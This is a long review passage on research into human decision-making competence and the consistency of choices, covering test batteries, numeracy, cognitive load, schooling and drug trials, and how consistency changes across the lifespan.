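| Part | What a high score requires | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | Picking the option that a stated rule selects | 0.73 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring money that is already lost | 0.54 |
| Resistance to framing | Giving the same answer to positive and negative descriptions | 0.62 |
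| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that do not contradict one another | 0.72 |
| Under/overconfidence | Being about as sure of one's answers as one is accurate | 0.77 |
| Recognizing social norms | Estimating how many peers approve of acts such as stealing | 0.64 |

Only resistance to framing directly tests whether preferences are coherent, while consistency in risk perception tests the coherence of beliefs. A seventh part came closer to expected utility theory because it tested whether people made the same choice whether a gamble had one stage or two. The researchers dropped it because of its low reliability and validity, according to UBC Sauder's *Adult – Decision Making Competence*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological tests.

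The total score had a reliability of 0.83 in Pittsburgh and 0.81 in a later sample of 214 people aged 30, but this doesn't show the battery measures a single skill. In the later sample, the average correlation between the parts was only 0.15. If each part were another measure of the same skill, the total would have a reliability of 6 × 0.15 / (1 + 5 × 0.15), or 0.51. The figure of 0.81 is higher because it also includes lasting differences in skills that only one part measures.

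### Competence scores and life outcomes

The battery's total score correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices and at 0.50 with a test of reading comprehension. It therefore shares 37 percent of its variance with the matrices, so the battery is useful mainly if the remaining variance predicts something important.

The researchers asked the Pittsburgh participants which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced in the past ten years, from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. They counted an outcome only for people who could have experienced it, so missing a flight counted only for people who had flown. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015) compared the lower-scoring and higher-scoring halves of the sample.

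| Outcome | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction before a lease ended | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| A night in a jail cell | 13.1% | 2.9% |
| Divorce | 26.2% | 9.3% |
| More than $5,000 of credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% |
| Average over all 41 outcomes | 32.3% | 24.8% |

Some of these outcomes are poor evidence of bad decisions. A divorce can be the best way out of a bad marriage, and people can only run up a large credit card debt if a lender gives them the credit. Poverty also explains part of the difference. When Parker and his co-authors adjusted for age and socio-economic status, the link between the total score and bad outcomes shrank by about two-fifths.

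The link also held after the original study controlled for ability, including scores on the matrices and reading comprehension. But no test measures ability perfectly, so controlling for these two removes only part of its influence, and intelligence may still explain some of the remaining link.

The later sample gives weaker support. Its members belonged to a long-running study of drug abuse, which recruited many of them because their fathers had abused drugs. At 30, those with higher competence scores had engaged in less delinquency and used less cannabis, but most of these links were no longer statistically significant once Parker and colleagues controlled for two measures of cognitive ability.

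That study also found that decision-making competence persists over time. At 19, 146 of the participants had taken a youth version of the battery, and their total scores on the youth and adult versions correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after the controls for ability. The correlation was 0.55 for applying decision rules, but 0.17 for resistance to framing and 0.07 for consistency in risk perception. The youth version's framing test had a reliability of 0.19. Correcting for this and for the adult test's reliability of 0.70 raises the framing correlation to about 0.47, so resistance to framing may be a fairly stable trait that the youth version measured badly. Correcting the correlation for risk perception in the same way raises it only to about 0.13.

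### Stanovich's test of rational thinking

Stanovich's Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) is much broader. In *The Rationality Quotient*, Stanovich, West and Toplak describe 20 subtests, which they gave to 747 people. Besides problems on probability, logic and framing, the CART includes questions about finance and common risks, and superstition and belief in conspiracy theories lower the score. The full test takes up to three hours, according to a reader's notes on the book (Scattered Thoughts, *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking*, 2017). According to the same notes, Stanovich and his co-authors think the A-DMC depends too heavily on mental processing power.

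Three of the subtests check whether irrelevant context changes people's answers, which is close to testing coherence. Another gives higher scores to people who pass up an immediate reward for a larger, later one, so an impatient person would lose points even if her preferences were coherent. The subtest uses interest rates on short-term loans as its standard. This gives some reason to call extreme impatience a mistake, since a person who needs money now could borrow it for less than she would lose by taking the smaller reward.

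Critics pointed to the full CART's correlation of 0.695 with verbal ability. Ritchie wrote in his *Book Review*, "So much for 'what intelligence tests miss'." A shorter version, which Stanovich and his co-authors gave to 372 students, correlated with ability at only 0.50. The lower figure is not surprising, because the students probably differed less in ability and the short form leaves out most of the questions that require specific knowledge.

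Stanovich and his co-authors reply that reading comprehension correlates with intelligence at 0.6 to 0.7, but psychologists still find it useful to identify intelligent people who read badly. This is a fair defence of measuring rationality separately from intelligence, but in making it they give up much of the earlier claim that the two are only weakly related.

The notes in Scattered Thoughts raise a different objection. Stanovich wants to know how people usually think, but many of the questions on the CART look like exam problems, and anyone who has studied probability will recognise what they test. A person may apply the right rule on the test and never think of it when her doctor gives her a test result.

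The subtests may also mix several skills. Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 185 engineering students. They found that all the questions measured one underlying trait in two of the 12 subtests, only some did in three, and no group of questions did in the other seven. Boredom may have affected the results, since the students left an average of 20 percent of the answers blank, and the researchers marked many of the blanks as wrong. Stanovich and his co-authors expect some subtests to mix skills, because someone can learn one rule of probability without learning another. If so, the total score combines several skills rather than measuring a single ability.

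### What numeracy adds

Several parts of both batteries require people to work with numbers, so the scores may partly reflect numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities and proportions. Researchers often measure it with the Berlin Numeracy Test. One of its questions, which appears in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, is how many of 50 throws of a five-sided die will show 1, 3 or 5 on average. The answer is 30, because those numbers are on three of the five sides.

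When the psychologist Edward Cokely and his colleagues introduced the Berlin Numeracy Test in 2012, they reported that it predicted how well people understood information about everyday risks, such as claims about medical treatments. In their data, adding it to tests of intelligence, working memory and cognitive reflection improved the prediction. Numeracy also seems to be related to how well people choose, and psychologists have proposed three explanations.

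Numerate people may choose between gambles by calculating their average payoffs. In one row of a price list that Sinayev and Peters used, the safe gamble gives a 40 percent chance of $2.00 and otherwise $1.60, while the risky one gives a 40 percent chance of $3.85 and otherwise $0.10. The averages are $1.76 for the safe gamble and $1.60 for the risky one. In the next row both chances rise to 50 percent and the averages become $1.80 and about $1.98, so someone who chooses by averages switches to the risky gamble. More numerate people chose the gamble with the higher average more often, but they may only have been less averse to risk, not more coherent.

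In 2009 Cokely and Colleen Kelley asked people to think aloud while choosing between gambles. People with higher ability more often chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, but they rarely calculated the average. They made a larger number of simple comparisons, for example by restating a probability or comparing the sizes of the prizes. On this account, numerate people choose better because they use their time to look at a gamble in more ways, and explicit calculation is probably not the main explanation.

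Numbers may also mean more to numerate people. In 2006 Ellen Peters and her colleagues asked one group to rate a bet that paid $9 with a 7 in 36 chance and otherwise nothing. Another group rated the same bet, except that losing cost 5 cents. The second bet is worse, yet highly numerate people found it more attractive, probably because $9 looks large next to 5 cents. Less numerate people rated the two bets about the same. Numeracy can thus lead people to rate a dominated bet higher, at least when each person sees only one of the two.

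### Reflection or calculation?

Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) predicts many of the same decisions as numeracy does, and its puzzles require arithmetic. Sinayev and Peters tried to separate reflection from calculation by sorting wrong answers. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, someone who says the ball costs 10 cents has not checked her first response, while someone who says 15 cents has resisted the tempting answer but miscalculated. They therefore scored reflection as the share of puzzles on which a person avoided the tempting answer, and calculation as the share of those puzzles that she got right.

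Calculation was harder than Frederick had assumed. In the first study, of over 1,400 Americans, 78 percent gave the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents, while 14 percent were right and 8 percent made some other mistake. So more than a third of those who avoided the tempting answer were still wrong.

The second study used an American survey panel whose members had also taken a separate numeracy test and four intelligence tests that didn't involve numbers. Sinayev and Peters combined seven measures of decision-making into a bias score and asked about five financial outcomes, such as having retirement savings and avoiding payday loans. They added their measures to the analysis one at a time, and the table shows how much of the variance each step explained.

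| Added at each step | Decision biases | Financial outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, age, education and income | 2% | 6% |
| Intelligence | 2% | 1% |
| Reflection | 0.4%* | 0.2%* |
| Calculation | 1% | under 0.1%* |
| Numeracy | 2% | 1% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The measures were entered in an order that favoured reflection, because a measure entered early is credited with any predictive power it shares with later ones. Reflection still added almost nothing. Numeracy predicted both results even after all the other measures had been entered, though its effect was small. Someone who answered one of the six numeracy questions correctly could expect 78.5 percent of her financial outcomes to be good, compared with 85 percent for someone who answered five correctly.

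Two of the seven measures in the bias score, impatience and aversion to risk, are preferences rather than errors. But numeracy also predicted coherence. More numerate people were less likely to switch back and forth on the price list, and they gave fewer contradictory probabilities, such as an 80 percent chance of driving without an accident and a 40 percent chance of having one. Reflection did not improve either prediction.

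The evidence about intelligence is less conclusive. The combined score from the four intelligence tests had a reliability of only 0.48, so numeracy may have predicted decisions partly because it captured general ability that those tests missed. The reflection score was also limited as a predictor, because it was based on three puzzles and could take only four values.

Pennycook and Ross (2016), in a *Commentary* on the study, argued that its tasks were poorly suited to detecting the effects of reflection. Reflection is partly a willingness to think, and people who stand to gain money have a reason to think whatever their disposition. When they applied the same scoring to earlier data, reflection predicted weaker religious belief and less traditional moral values, while calculation and numeracy predicted neither. This shows that the puzzles measure more than arithmetic, but not that reflective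 people decide better, because there is no agreed right answer on religion.

Meyer and colleagues provide a stronger reply. They had 4,407 participants answer the reflection puzzles and mathematics problems, then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score on the eight puzzles rose from 2.7 to 3.9. If the puzzles predicted other results only because they require mathematics, the corrected scores, which contain fewer careless mistakes, should have predicted those results better.

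That was true for numeracy, but not for choices about risk and delay. When the analysis included both scores, people who did one standard deviation better at the first attempt scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the measure of these choices, while the corrected score made almost no difference. The first-attempt score was also a much better predictor of success on trick questions that needed little or no mathematics.

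The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Sinayev and Peters mostly studied numerical errors, which numeracy should help people avoid. Meyer and colleagues measured preferences by counting how often people chose the options that high scorers had chosen in Frederick's original study. Their results show that reflective people have somewhat different preferences, but not that those preferences are more coherent.

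### Open-minded thinking

Numeracy and intelligence may not be enough to explain who avoids biases. In the CART data, as in the results of Erceg and colleagues, actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider other views and change one's mind, also plays a large role. When Stanovich and his co-authors used SAT scores and a questionnaire on open-minded thinking to predict CART scores, the two did about equally well on many subtests, and the questionnaire predicted the total score better.

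This is surprising for a self-report questionnaire. The SAT scores were also self-reported, and about half of the online participants gave none, so the comparison probably understates how well ability predicts performance. Some of the CART's subtests are themselves questionnaires about beliefs, which may favour another questionnaire as a predictor. But open-mindedness also predicted success on problems with right and wrong answers, including numerical ones.

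### Does training help?

If numeracy itself improves decisions, teaching it should help. Peters and her colleagues tested this in a nine-week experiment, published in 2017, with students in a statistics course. A randomly chosen group also wrote about their most important values, an exercise meant to make students less defensive about a subject they find threatening. By the end of the course, this group had higher numeracy and financial literacy scores than the other students and reported healthier behaviour. The result is encouraging, but writing about values might have improved health habits directly, and the experiment did not test whether the students' preferences became more coherent.

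Other experiments have taught decision rules directly. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe a high-school history course in which students examined the decisions of historical figures. The course improved students' decision-making competence and their knowledge of history. In another study, people trained in the sunk-cost rule were more likely to recognise when it applied and to follow it. Such lessons may work because they teach people a rule they didn't know, which would help even if their numeracy and intelligence stayed the same.

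## Memory load, time pressure and schooling: experiments that change the capacity to think

Most of the evidence linking cognitive ability to consistent choice comes from comparing different people, which cannot show that ability causes the consistency. Longer schooling might improve both. People who concentrate on any task a researcher gives them will also do better on both an ability test and a series of budget choices, even if the two require different skills. Consistency could even lead to higher test scores, if people who make consistent plans stay at school longer.

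An experiment avoids these problems by changing people's capacity to think. If a researcher randomly splits people into two groups and makes thinking harder for one, the groups will differ only by chance in schooling, diligence and everything else. Any large difference in consistency must then come from the change. But researchers can't temporarily lower a person's intelligence, so they use substitutes, such as giving people something to remember or too little time to decide.

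### Eight digits in Athens

Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, tested 178 undergraduates at the Agricultural University of Athens. In each round, a student saw a number for four seconds, completed a task and then had ten seconds to type the number from memory. The number had eight digits for 87 students and one digit for the other 91. In 60 of the 75 rounds, the task was a budget choice between two accounts, as in the Dutch panel. The other 15 rounds were split equally among multiplication, addition and a task that only required clicking a button.

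At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the student for either the number or the task. A correct number earned €9 and a correct sum €7, which gave students a reason to keep the number in mind. The economists used 60 budgets because the memory load might make people choose at random, and a short test would not reveal this. In simulations, 66 percent of random choosers had a CCEI of at least 0.95 with 10 budgets, but only 2 out of 50,000 did with 60.

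| | One digit | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers recalled correctly | 97.7% | 33.6% |
| Buttons clicked in time | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Additions correct | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Multiplications correct | 55.8% | 39.1% |
| Average CCEI | 0.894 | 0.917 |
| Average CCEI with mirrored choices (the stricter score) | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| Largest consistent set of choices, out of 60 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Share of points in the cheaper account | 49.8% | 48.6% |

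The load clearly impaired arithmetic, but each of the differences in the last four rows could easily have arisen by chance. Drichoutis and Nayga calculated the CCEI with two algorithms and reached the same conclusion with both.

They planned the sample to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a CCEI difference of roughly 0.05. That is about twice the gap between the most and least educated people in the Dutch panel, although they call it a small effect. The estimate is more informative than this calculation. After adjustment for age, sex, matrix scores and other characteristics, the eight-digit group scored 0.025 higher, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so a fall of more than about 0.015 is unlikely. The estimate for the stricter score is less precise, and that score could have fallen by as much as 0.07.

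The students had also attempted nine of Raven's matrices before the experiment. Each extra correct answer was associated with a CCEI 0.013 higher, and Drichoutis and Nayga suggest that lasting ability may matter more than a temporary load. The data don't establish this, because the experiment could have failed to detect a load that lowered the CCEI by 0.013.

Budget choices may need little working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds. Students recalled all eight digits after 37 percent of budget choices and 34 percent of button clicks, but after only 9 percent of multiplications. They also had no time limit on budget choices, so they could make up for the load by taking longer.

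Tiredness had a similar result in an experiment by Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie, as described by Drichoutis and Nayga. The researchers recruited people who were at their best either in the morning or in the evening, and randomly assigned them to a session at a good or bad time of day. Those who came at a bad time reported being sleepier but satisfied GARP just as well. The researchers did not check whether they also reasoned less well.

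### Why load can change measured preferences

Experiments on load and risk-taking have had mixed results. Deck and Jahedi surveyed earlier work and concluded that load generally makes people more risk-averse and less patient, and they found the same for choices about money in their own experiment. Benjamin and colleagues also found more risk aversion under load, as did Gerhardt and colleagues. But Castillo and his co-authors found that sleepy people took more risks. The Athens students' attitude to risk hardly changed.

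Some of these shifts may be noise that looks like a change in taste, as on the Danish price lists. But load could also change people's choices without making them more random. Suppose a woman normally puts most of her points in the cheaper account. With eight digits to remember, she puts the same number in each account in every round because that needs no thought. She now looks extremely averse to risk, yet her CCEI is 1, because someone who cared only about the smaller of the two accounts would choose the same way. If she put everything in the cheaper account instead, she would look indifferent to risk, and her CCEI would again be 1.

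Load does seem to make some choices noisier. In 2018 the psychologists Sebastian Olschewski, Jörg Rieskamp and Benjamin Scheibehenne reported that a memory task mainly made choices about gambles, delayed payments and games less consistent, and had little effect on preferences. They estimated consistency with a statistical model instead of testing GARP. This difference may explain the conflict with the Athens result, because a small slip can reverse a choice between two similar gambles, whereas moving a few points along a budget line often creates no contradiction.

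### Time pressure and ego depletion

Drichoutis and Nayga recommend adding a deadline to their design so that people can't compensate by slowing down. Most experiments on time pressure have instead examined preferences. Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann reported in 2013 that time pressure did not change people's risk aversion when they could only gain, but made them more risk averse when they could only lose. Enke, Graeber and Oprea found that a time limit made people's discounting look more hyperbolic.

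Time pressure may also be a less dependable way of reducing capacity. Drichoutis and Nayga cite an experiment by Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta that compared four techniques and found that memorizing numbers and recalling sounds were more reliable than remembering visual patterns or working under time pressure. People can also choose quickly without being careless, since Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants became more consistent with practice while choosing more than twice as fast.

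Two large projects have cast doubt on another technique, ego depletion. According to Roy Baumeister's theory, self-control uses up a limited resource, so a person who has just resisted temptation or concentrated hard will have less control over what she does next. A 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. In 2016, however, 23 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment with over 2,100 participants in total and found an effect of 0.04. A second project, with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants, found an effect of 0.06 in 2021, and both results were too small to distinguish from zero.

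Longer or more exhausting tasks than those used in these replications might still impair self-control. But the usual short tasks don't reliably reduce it, so we can learn little about whether self-control affects consistency from an experiment that uses them and finds no change.

### Before and after payday

Lack of money might also use up mental capacity, if worrying about bills leaves less attention for other things. Comparing rich and poor people cannot test this. As the economist Leandro Carvalho explains in the USC Schaeffer Center's *Poverty and Decision Making*, bad decisions can make people poor, and lower cognitive ability could cause both bad decisions and poverty.

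Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned low-income American households to complete an online survey shortly before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday had less cash and less in their bank accounts. They did no worse on cognitive tests than those surveyed after, took similar risks and made decisions of similar quality. They appeared more present-biased in choices about money, but not in choices about when to do a tedious task.

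The contrast suggests that their preferences had not changed. A woman whose rent is due tomorrow has good reason to take a smaller payment today, even if she is usually patient, but an empty bank account gives her no reason to postpone work. Payday made no difference to cognitive scores, so the experiment cannot show how a loss of capacity would affect consistency. It is also weak evidence about the effects of years of poverty, since both groups were poor. A later paper, *Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor* (Akesaka, Eibich and colleagues, 2021), reports that poor people's attitudes to risk do change over the payday cycle.

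### A year of school support in Malawi

The best evidence that increasing capacity can improve consistency comes from a trial in Malawi, where secondary schools charge fees and many girls leave early. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi and their co-authors published the trial in *Science* in 2018. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials of policies against poverty, summarizes it in *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*.

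The researchers used a computer to select classrooms at random in all 33 public secondary schools in four rural districts around Lilongwe. For one year, girls in the selected classrooms received their school fees and a small monthly stipend, worth about $70 in total, as long as they stayed in school. The study of decision-making covered about 2,800 girls in the ninth and tenth grades.

Support helped the ninth-graders most. They were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass the national examination at the end of tenth grade. J-PAL reports no such gains for the girls who were already in tenth grade, but *Can Financial Education Support Increase Economic Rationality?*, a conference abstract about the trial, reports a 4.6-point gain in their examination passes.

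Four years after the support, the young women chose between gambles on budget lines and divided money between earlier and later dates. The researchers scored both sets of choices for consistency with GARP. Among those who had been in ninth grade, the supported group scored 3.3 percentage points higher on the risk choices and 3.1 points higher on the time choices. These CCEI gains of about 0.03 are similar to the education gap in the Dutch panel. Consistency did not improve among those who had been in tenth grade.

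The researchers had partly predicted this result, which matters because a result found in only one of two groups could be luck. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan for "The Impacts of Female Education"*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2016) named the CCEI as an outcome before they analyzed any data, and predicted larger effects where the support had done more for girls' education. However, they did not single out ninth grade, and they planned to measure education mainly by years of schooling, which did not increase across the two grades combined.

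The young women had also taken tests of cognitive ability and personality. Changes in their scores and in their economic preferences accounted for only about a third of the gain in consistency. The researchers concluded that schooling improves decisions partly in ways that the tests did not measure.

The other two-thirds of schooling's effect may still partly reflect ability, because controlling for an imperfect test removes only part of ability's influence. If schooling worked only by raising ability, and 60 percent of the variation in test scores within each group reflected real differences in ability, the controls would remove only 60 percent of the effect. Ability could explain the whole effect only if the tests were very unreliable.

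The trial also changed more than schooling. The stipend gave girls money to manage, and staying in school may have affected when they married or what work they found. The trial is good evidence that the program as a whole made choices more consistent, but not that higher intelligence was the reason.

In two randomized trials, financial lessons made students' choices more consistent over time. In *The Impact of Financial Education on Adolescents' Intertemporal Choices*, high school students who took the lessons also conformed more closely to the law of demand, under which people choose less of something when its price rises. In *Financial Literacy, Experimental Preference Measures and Field Behavior*, Schneider (2023) found that lessons also made 16-year-olds more patient and more averse to risk, with effects lasting up to almost five years. The increase in risk aversion suggests that learning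 to decide well does not always make people take more risks. The trial also shows that one course can change both preferences and their coherence.

### A pill for attention

Chung, Doren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention*, tried to improve people's choices within hours. They gave 160 healthy adults in Zurich one of three drugs that affect attention, or a placebo, without telling them which. Each person then chose from 20 menus of 11 gambles, adapted from the Malawi trial, with up to 15 seconds per menu.

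The clearest results were for reboxetine, a drug that increases the activity of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain. People who took it chose dominated gambles 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent on the placebo. Of the 40 people in each group, 34 on reboxetine and 25 on the placebo never chose one. The reboxetine group also had fewer GARP violations and looked at the better gambles sooner and for longer, but their attitude to risk did not clearly change. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and nicotine had weaker effects.

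Chung and colleagues adjusted their main analysis for the stress hormone cortisol, which reboxetine also raises, to isolate the effect of attention. Their estimates therefore don't show the full effect of taking the pill. The adjusted fall in dominated choices was 3.3 percentage points, nearly the placebo group's entire rate, so the unadjusted difference of 1.5 points is probably a safer guide. They also compared three drugs on six measures of rationality without specifying all the measures in advance, and the result on one measure was in the opposite direction. The finding needs to be replicated in a larger study.

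### Removing options one at a time

An experimenter can make the choice less demanding instead of increasing a person's capacity. In a trial registered as *Economic Rationality under Cognitive Limitations* (2025), the economist Rui Guan tests whether people with lower cognitive ability choose more consistently if they eliminate options one at a time.

Suppose a woman can't keep all 11 gambles in mind. If she has to pick one directly, she may overlook her favourite and take the best of the few she has noticed. If she eliminates them one by one, she needs to compare only two gambles at each step and drop the one she likes less. Her favourite is never the worse of any two, so it survives all ten steps. This assumes that she compares gambles without error. If she had a 5 percent chance of dropping her favourite at each step, it would survive only about 60 percent of the time.

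Guan planned to recruit 600 people online and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would eliminate options, another would examine every option before choosing, and the third would choose directly but have to spend at least 35 seconds on each menu. The third group would test whether elimination helps only by making people take longer. Each person would make 24 choices to test for GARP violations and later take a reasoning test. The main comparison, between elimination and examination, would use only people who score at or below the median on that test.

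The trial can reliably detect only a large effect. With about 100 lower-scoring people in each group, the share who satisfy GARP would have to rise from 41.2 to 60.5 percent for Guan to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Guan scheduled the sessions for December 2025 and January 2026. The registry entry was last updated a few days before they were due to start and contains no results. The registry also lists no results for an earlier trial of the method, registered as *Decision-making Procedures, Rational Choice and Welfare*, which Guan completed with 253 people in 2020.

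### Is a memory load like lower ability?

People with better working memory tend to do better on reasoning tests, which is the main reason to treat a memory load as a temporary loss of ability. If that is right, a load should most harm people with little spare capacity. Drichoutis and Nayga found no sign that students with lower matrix scores suffered more. But the students solved more than seven of the nine matrices on average, so few of them may have been near their limit.

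A memory load also leaves a person's knowledge intact. The Athens students read the instructions and worked through examples before they had any numbers to remember. A student who had already understood that she should put more points in the cheaper account could apply that rule 60 times while remembering eight digits. Someone of lower ability may never work out the rule, and may have learned fewer such rules at school. The Malawi trial could change what the girls knew, which may be why it affected consistency when the load did not.

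How long the change lasts cannot be the only difference, because reboxetine seemed to work within hours. Attention may matter more than memory for these tasks. When all the options are on a screen, a person has little to memorize, but she still has to notice the better gamble to choose it.

The Athens result is therefore good evidence that people who understand a simple choice can make it consistently under memory load, but weak evidence about whether lasting differences in ability affect consistency. An experiment would imitate low ability more closely if it loaded people's memory while they were still learning the task.

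## Children, adults and the old: consistency over the lifespan

Growing up and growing old change people's capacity to think much more than a memory load or a pill, whose effects are small and last a few hours at most. Most adults can solve reasoning problems that almost no seven-year-old can, and their scores on unfamiliar problems fall later in life. If consistency depended mainly on cognitive ability, the two should rise and fall together. Comparing ages is a rougher test than a randomized experiment, though, because experience, health and schooling also change with age.

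### Chips and juice in Oregon

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested 31 second-graders and 42 sixth-graders at public schools in Eugene, Oregon, and 55 economics undergraduates. Many of the children couldn't do the arithmetic needed to stay within a budget, so the economists did it for them. Each of 11 pages listed three to seven bundles of potato chips and fruit juice, all costing the same at prices the children never saw. A child circled the bundle she liked best on each page, then went through the pages again, changing any answers she wanted to. The economists picked one page, let her reconsider her answer and gave her the bundle she chose.

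| | Second grade (about 7) | Sixth grade (about 11) | Undergraduates (about 21) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices involved in a GARP violation, out of 11 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| No violations | 26% | 62% | 65% | 2% |
| Average CCEI | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The random choosers are simulated people who picked each bundle as often as the real participants did. Even the seven-year-olds were far more consistent than these simulated people, and by 11 the children matched the undergraduates. The CCEI differed little between the three groups, so the youngest children contradicted themselves more often than the others but not much more seriously.

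Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might reveal a difference between 11-year-olds and adults. Their own test was hard enough that 35 percent of the undergraduates contradicted themselves. But students probably care less than children about a bag of chips, so they may have chosen less carefully than they could have.

The economists had first tried graduate students and faculty in economics as the adult group. Most of them chose only chips or only juice on every page because they knew this would guarantee a perfect score, and later said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about the snacks. So able people can score well by choosing bundles they don't especially want.

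Among 37 sixth-graders with scores on a state mathematics test, those who did better had slightly fewer violations. The correlation was about −0.12, but with so few children the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.21. A link as strong as the one between cognitive reflection and consistency in the Dutch panel is therefore still possible.

### Why consistency can mature before reasoning

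A child can choose consistently without reasoning about consistency. Psychologists test transitive reasoning by, for example, telling a child that Ted is older than Bill and Bill is older than Jim, then asking whether Ted is older than Jim. Children seem to learn to answer such questions between the ages of 7 and 9. But a child who can't answer them will still make transitive choices among toys if she knows how much she likes each one and always takes the one she likes more.

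In *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) argue that children become consistent largely by learning what they like. They asked children aged 5 to 11 to choose from pairs of toys, pairs of ways to share with another child, and pairs of gambles. Neither transitive reasoning nor control of attention fully explained how consistency developed. With toys, children gradually learned what they liked most and least. With sharing they learned mainly what they liked most, and with gambles mainly what they liked least.

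*What Does It Mean to Choose Rationally?* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2020) reports that many five-year-olds chose between toys in loops, for example picking the ball over the whistle, the whistle over the ring and the ring over the ball. Most loops involved toys that were neither favourites nor least favourites. This is to be expected if children are sure only of their best and worst toys, because a toy that always wins or always loses can't be part of a loop. Seven toys make 35 possible groups of three, but a child who is sure of her best and worst can form a loop in only the 10 groups drawn from the other five. By age 11, children made almost no loops and chose as consistently as adults.

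Other errors last longer. In *Exploring Choice Errors in Children*, Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues (2024) studied 676 primary school pupils in and around Naples. Each child picked a favourite from every possible menu of two, three or four pencils, and did the same with pens. The share whose choices fitted a stable ranking rose from 14 percent in first grade to 47 percent in fifth. The test is strict. Someone choosing at random would produce a consistent set of 11 choices about once in 860 attempts, and a child who likes two pencils equally can fail without making a mistake.

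Children in the third to fifth grades also bet on where a token would land after falling down a board into one of eight equally likely pockets. First they chose between strips that won in five, six or seven pockets. The seven-pocket strip won wherever the others did, so it dominated them, yet only 59 percent of third-graders and 65 percent of fifth-graders chose it. The difference between the grades could be due to chance.

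In a harder task, children chose two of three strips to combine. The first strip covered the five leftmost pockets, the second the four leftmost, and the third the two rightmost. The first and third together win in seven pockets, but the first and second win in only five because they overlap. The share of children who chose the best pair rose from 32 percent in third grade, about what guessing would produce, to 56 percent in fifth grade.

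Caliari and colleagues (2026) report in a revised version of their paper that children's errors in choosing between pens and pencils had little to do with their errors in choosing between gambles. This is weak evidence against the idea that rational choice is a single skill, because each gambling task had one question and chance could have hidden a modest link.

The Naples schools provide better evidence that consistency and reasoning develop separately. Pupils at the schools in the poorest and richest areas started out equally bad at Raven's matrices, and the richer school then pulled ahead. In simple choices, however, the gap between the schools narrowed. Caliari and colleagues estimated how likely a child was to consider each pencil on a menu. The probability was 0.67 at the poorer school and 0.83 at the richer one in first grade, and 0.92 and 0.95 in fifth grade.

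Reasoning ability keeps improving for years after age 11, but simple choices apparently don't become more consistent. Above some fairly low level, more ability may not make people more consistent on tasks that mostly require them to know what they like. Children this age still have trouble with harder tasks, as the Chinese fifth-graders' guesses on price lists suggest.

### Older people on simple and complex choices

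In *Like cognitive function, decision making across the life span shows profound age-related changes*, Tymula, Belmaker and colleagues (2013) tested 135 people aged 12 to 90 on gambles with known and unknown odds, some over gains and others over losses. Healthy people over 65 were much less consistent in their choices than younger people. Adolescents and older people were also more averse to risk than people in midlife. In a Yale University press release that Medical Xpress (2013) republished, Ifat Levy, one of the researchers, called the study small.

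Other evidence fits the finding on consistency better than the finding on risk. *Aging and loss decision making* reports no difference in risk aversion between older and younger adults when they could gain money, but more risk aversion among the older group when they could lose it. If older people make more errors, some of these differences may come from the design of the tasks, as on the Danish price lists. A sure sum is also easier to understand than a gamble. When experimenters made the safe option more complicated, older adults no longer looked more risk averse in choices about gains.

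Older people seem to lose more consistency on some tasks than on others. In *Consistency in simple vs. complex choices by younger and older adults* (2019), Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues asked people to choose bundles of either two or three goods. With two goods, older adults had no more GARP violations than younger ones, and their violations were no more serious. With three goods, their violations were more frequent and more serious than those of younger adults. Working memory and IQ predicted consistency only in the three-good task, as one would expect if ability matters mainly when choices are demanding.

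In *Consistency in Simple vs. Complex Choices over the Life Cycle*, an earlier version of the paper, Carrillo, Brocas and Combs found that older people relied more on simple rules. These rules helped them choose consistently between two goods, which may explain how they kept up on the easier task. They could therefore score high even if they had become less able to weigh one good against another.

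The Dutch panel fits this explanation less well. People over 65 were less consistent than those under 35, even though they had only two accounts to consider. That task may have been harder than choosing between goods because it required people to read a graph and allow for chance. A small experiment could also miss a gap of that size, about 0.4 standard deviations. With 50 people in each age group, it would detect such a gap only half the time.

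In *Influences of Complexity on Decision Making in Young and Older Adults*, Badham and Hamilton asked people about their political, nutritional and medical preferences and then had them choose between politicians, foods and medicines. Age differences in how well the choices matched the stated preferences were much the same whether people had a little information or a lot. The experiment did not measure whether the choices contradicted one another.

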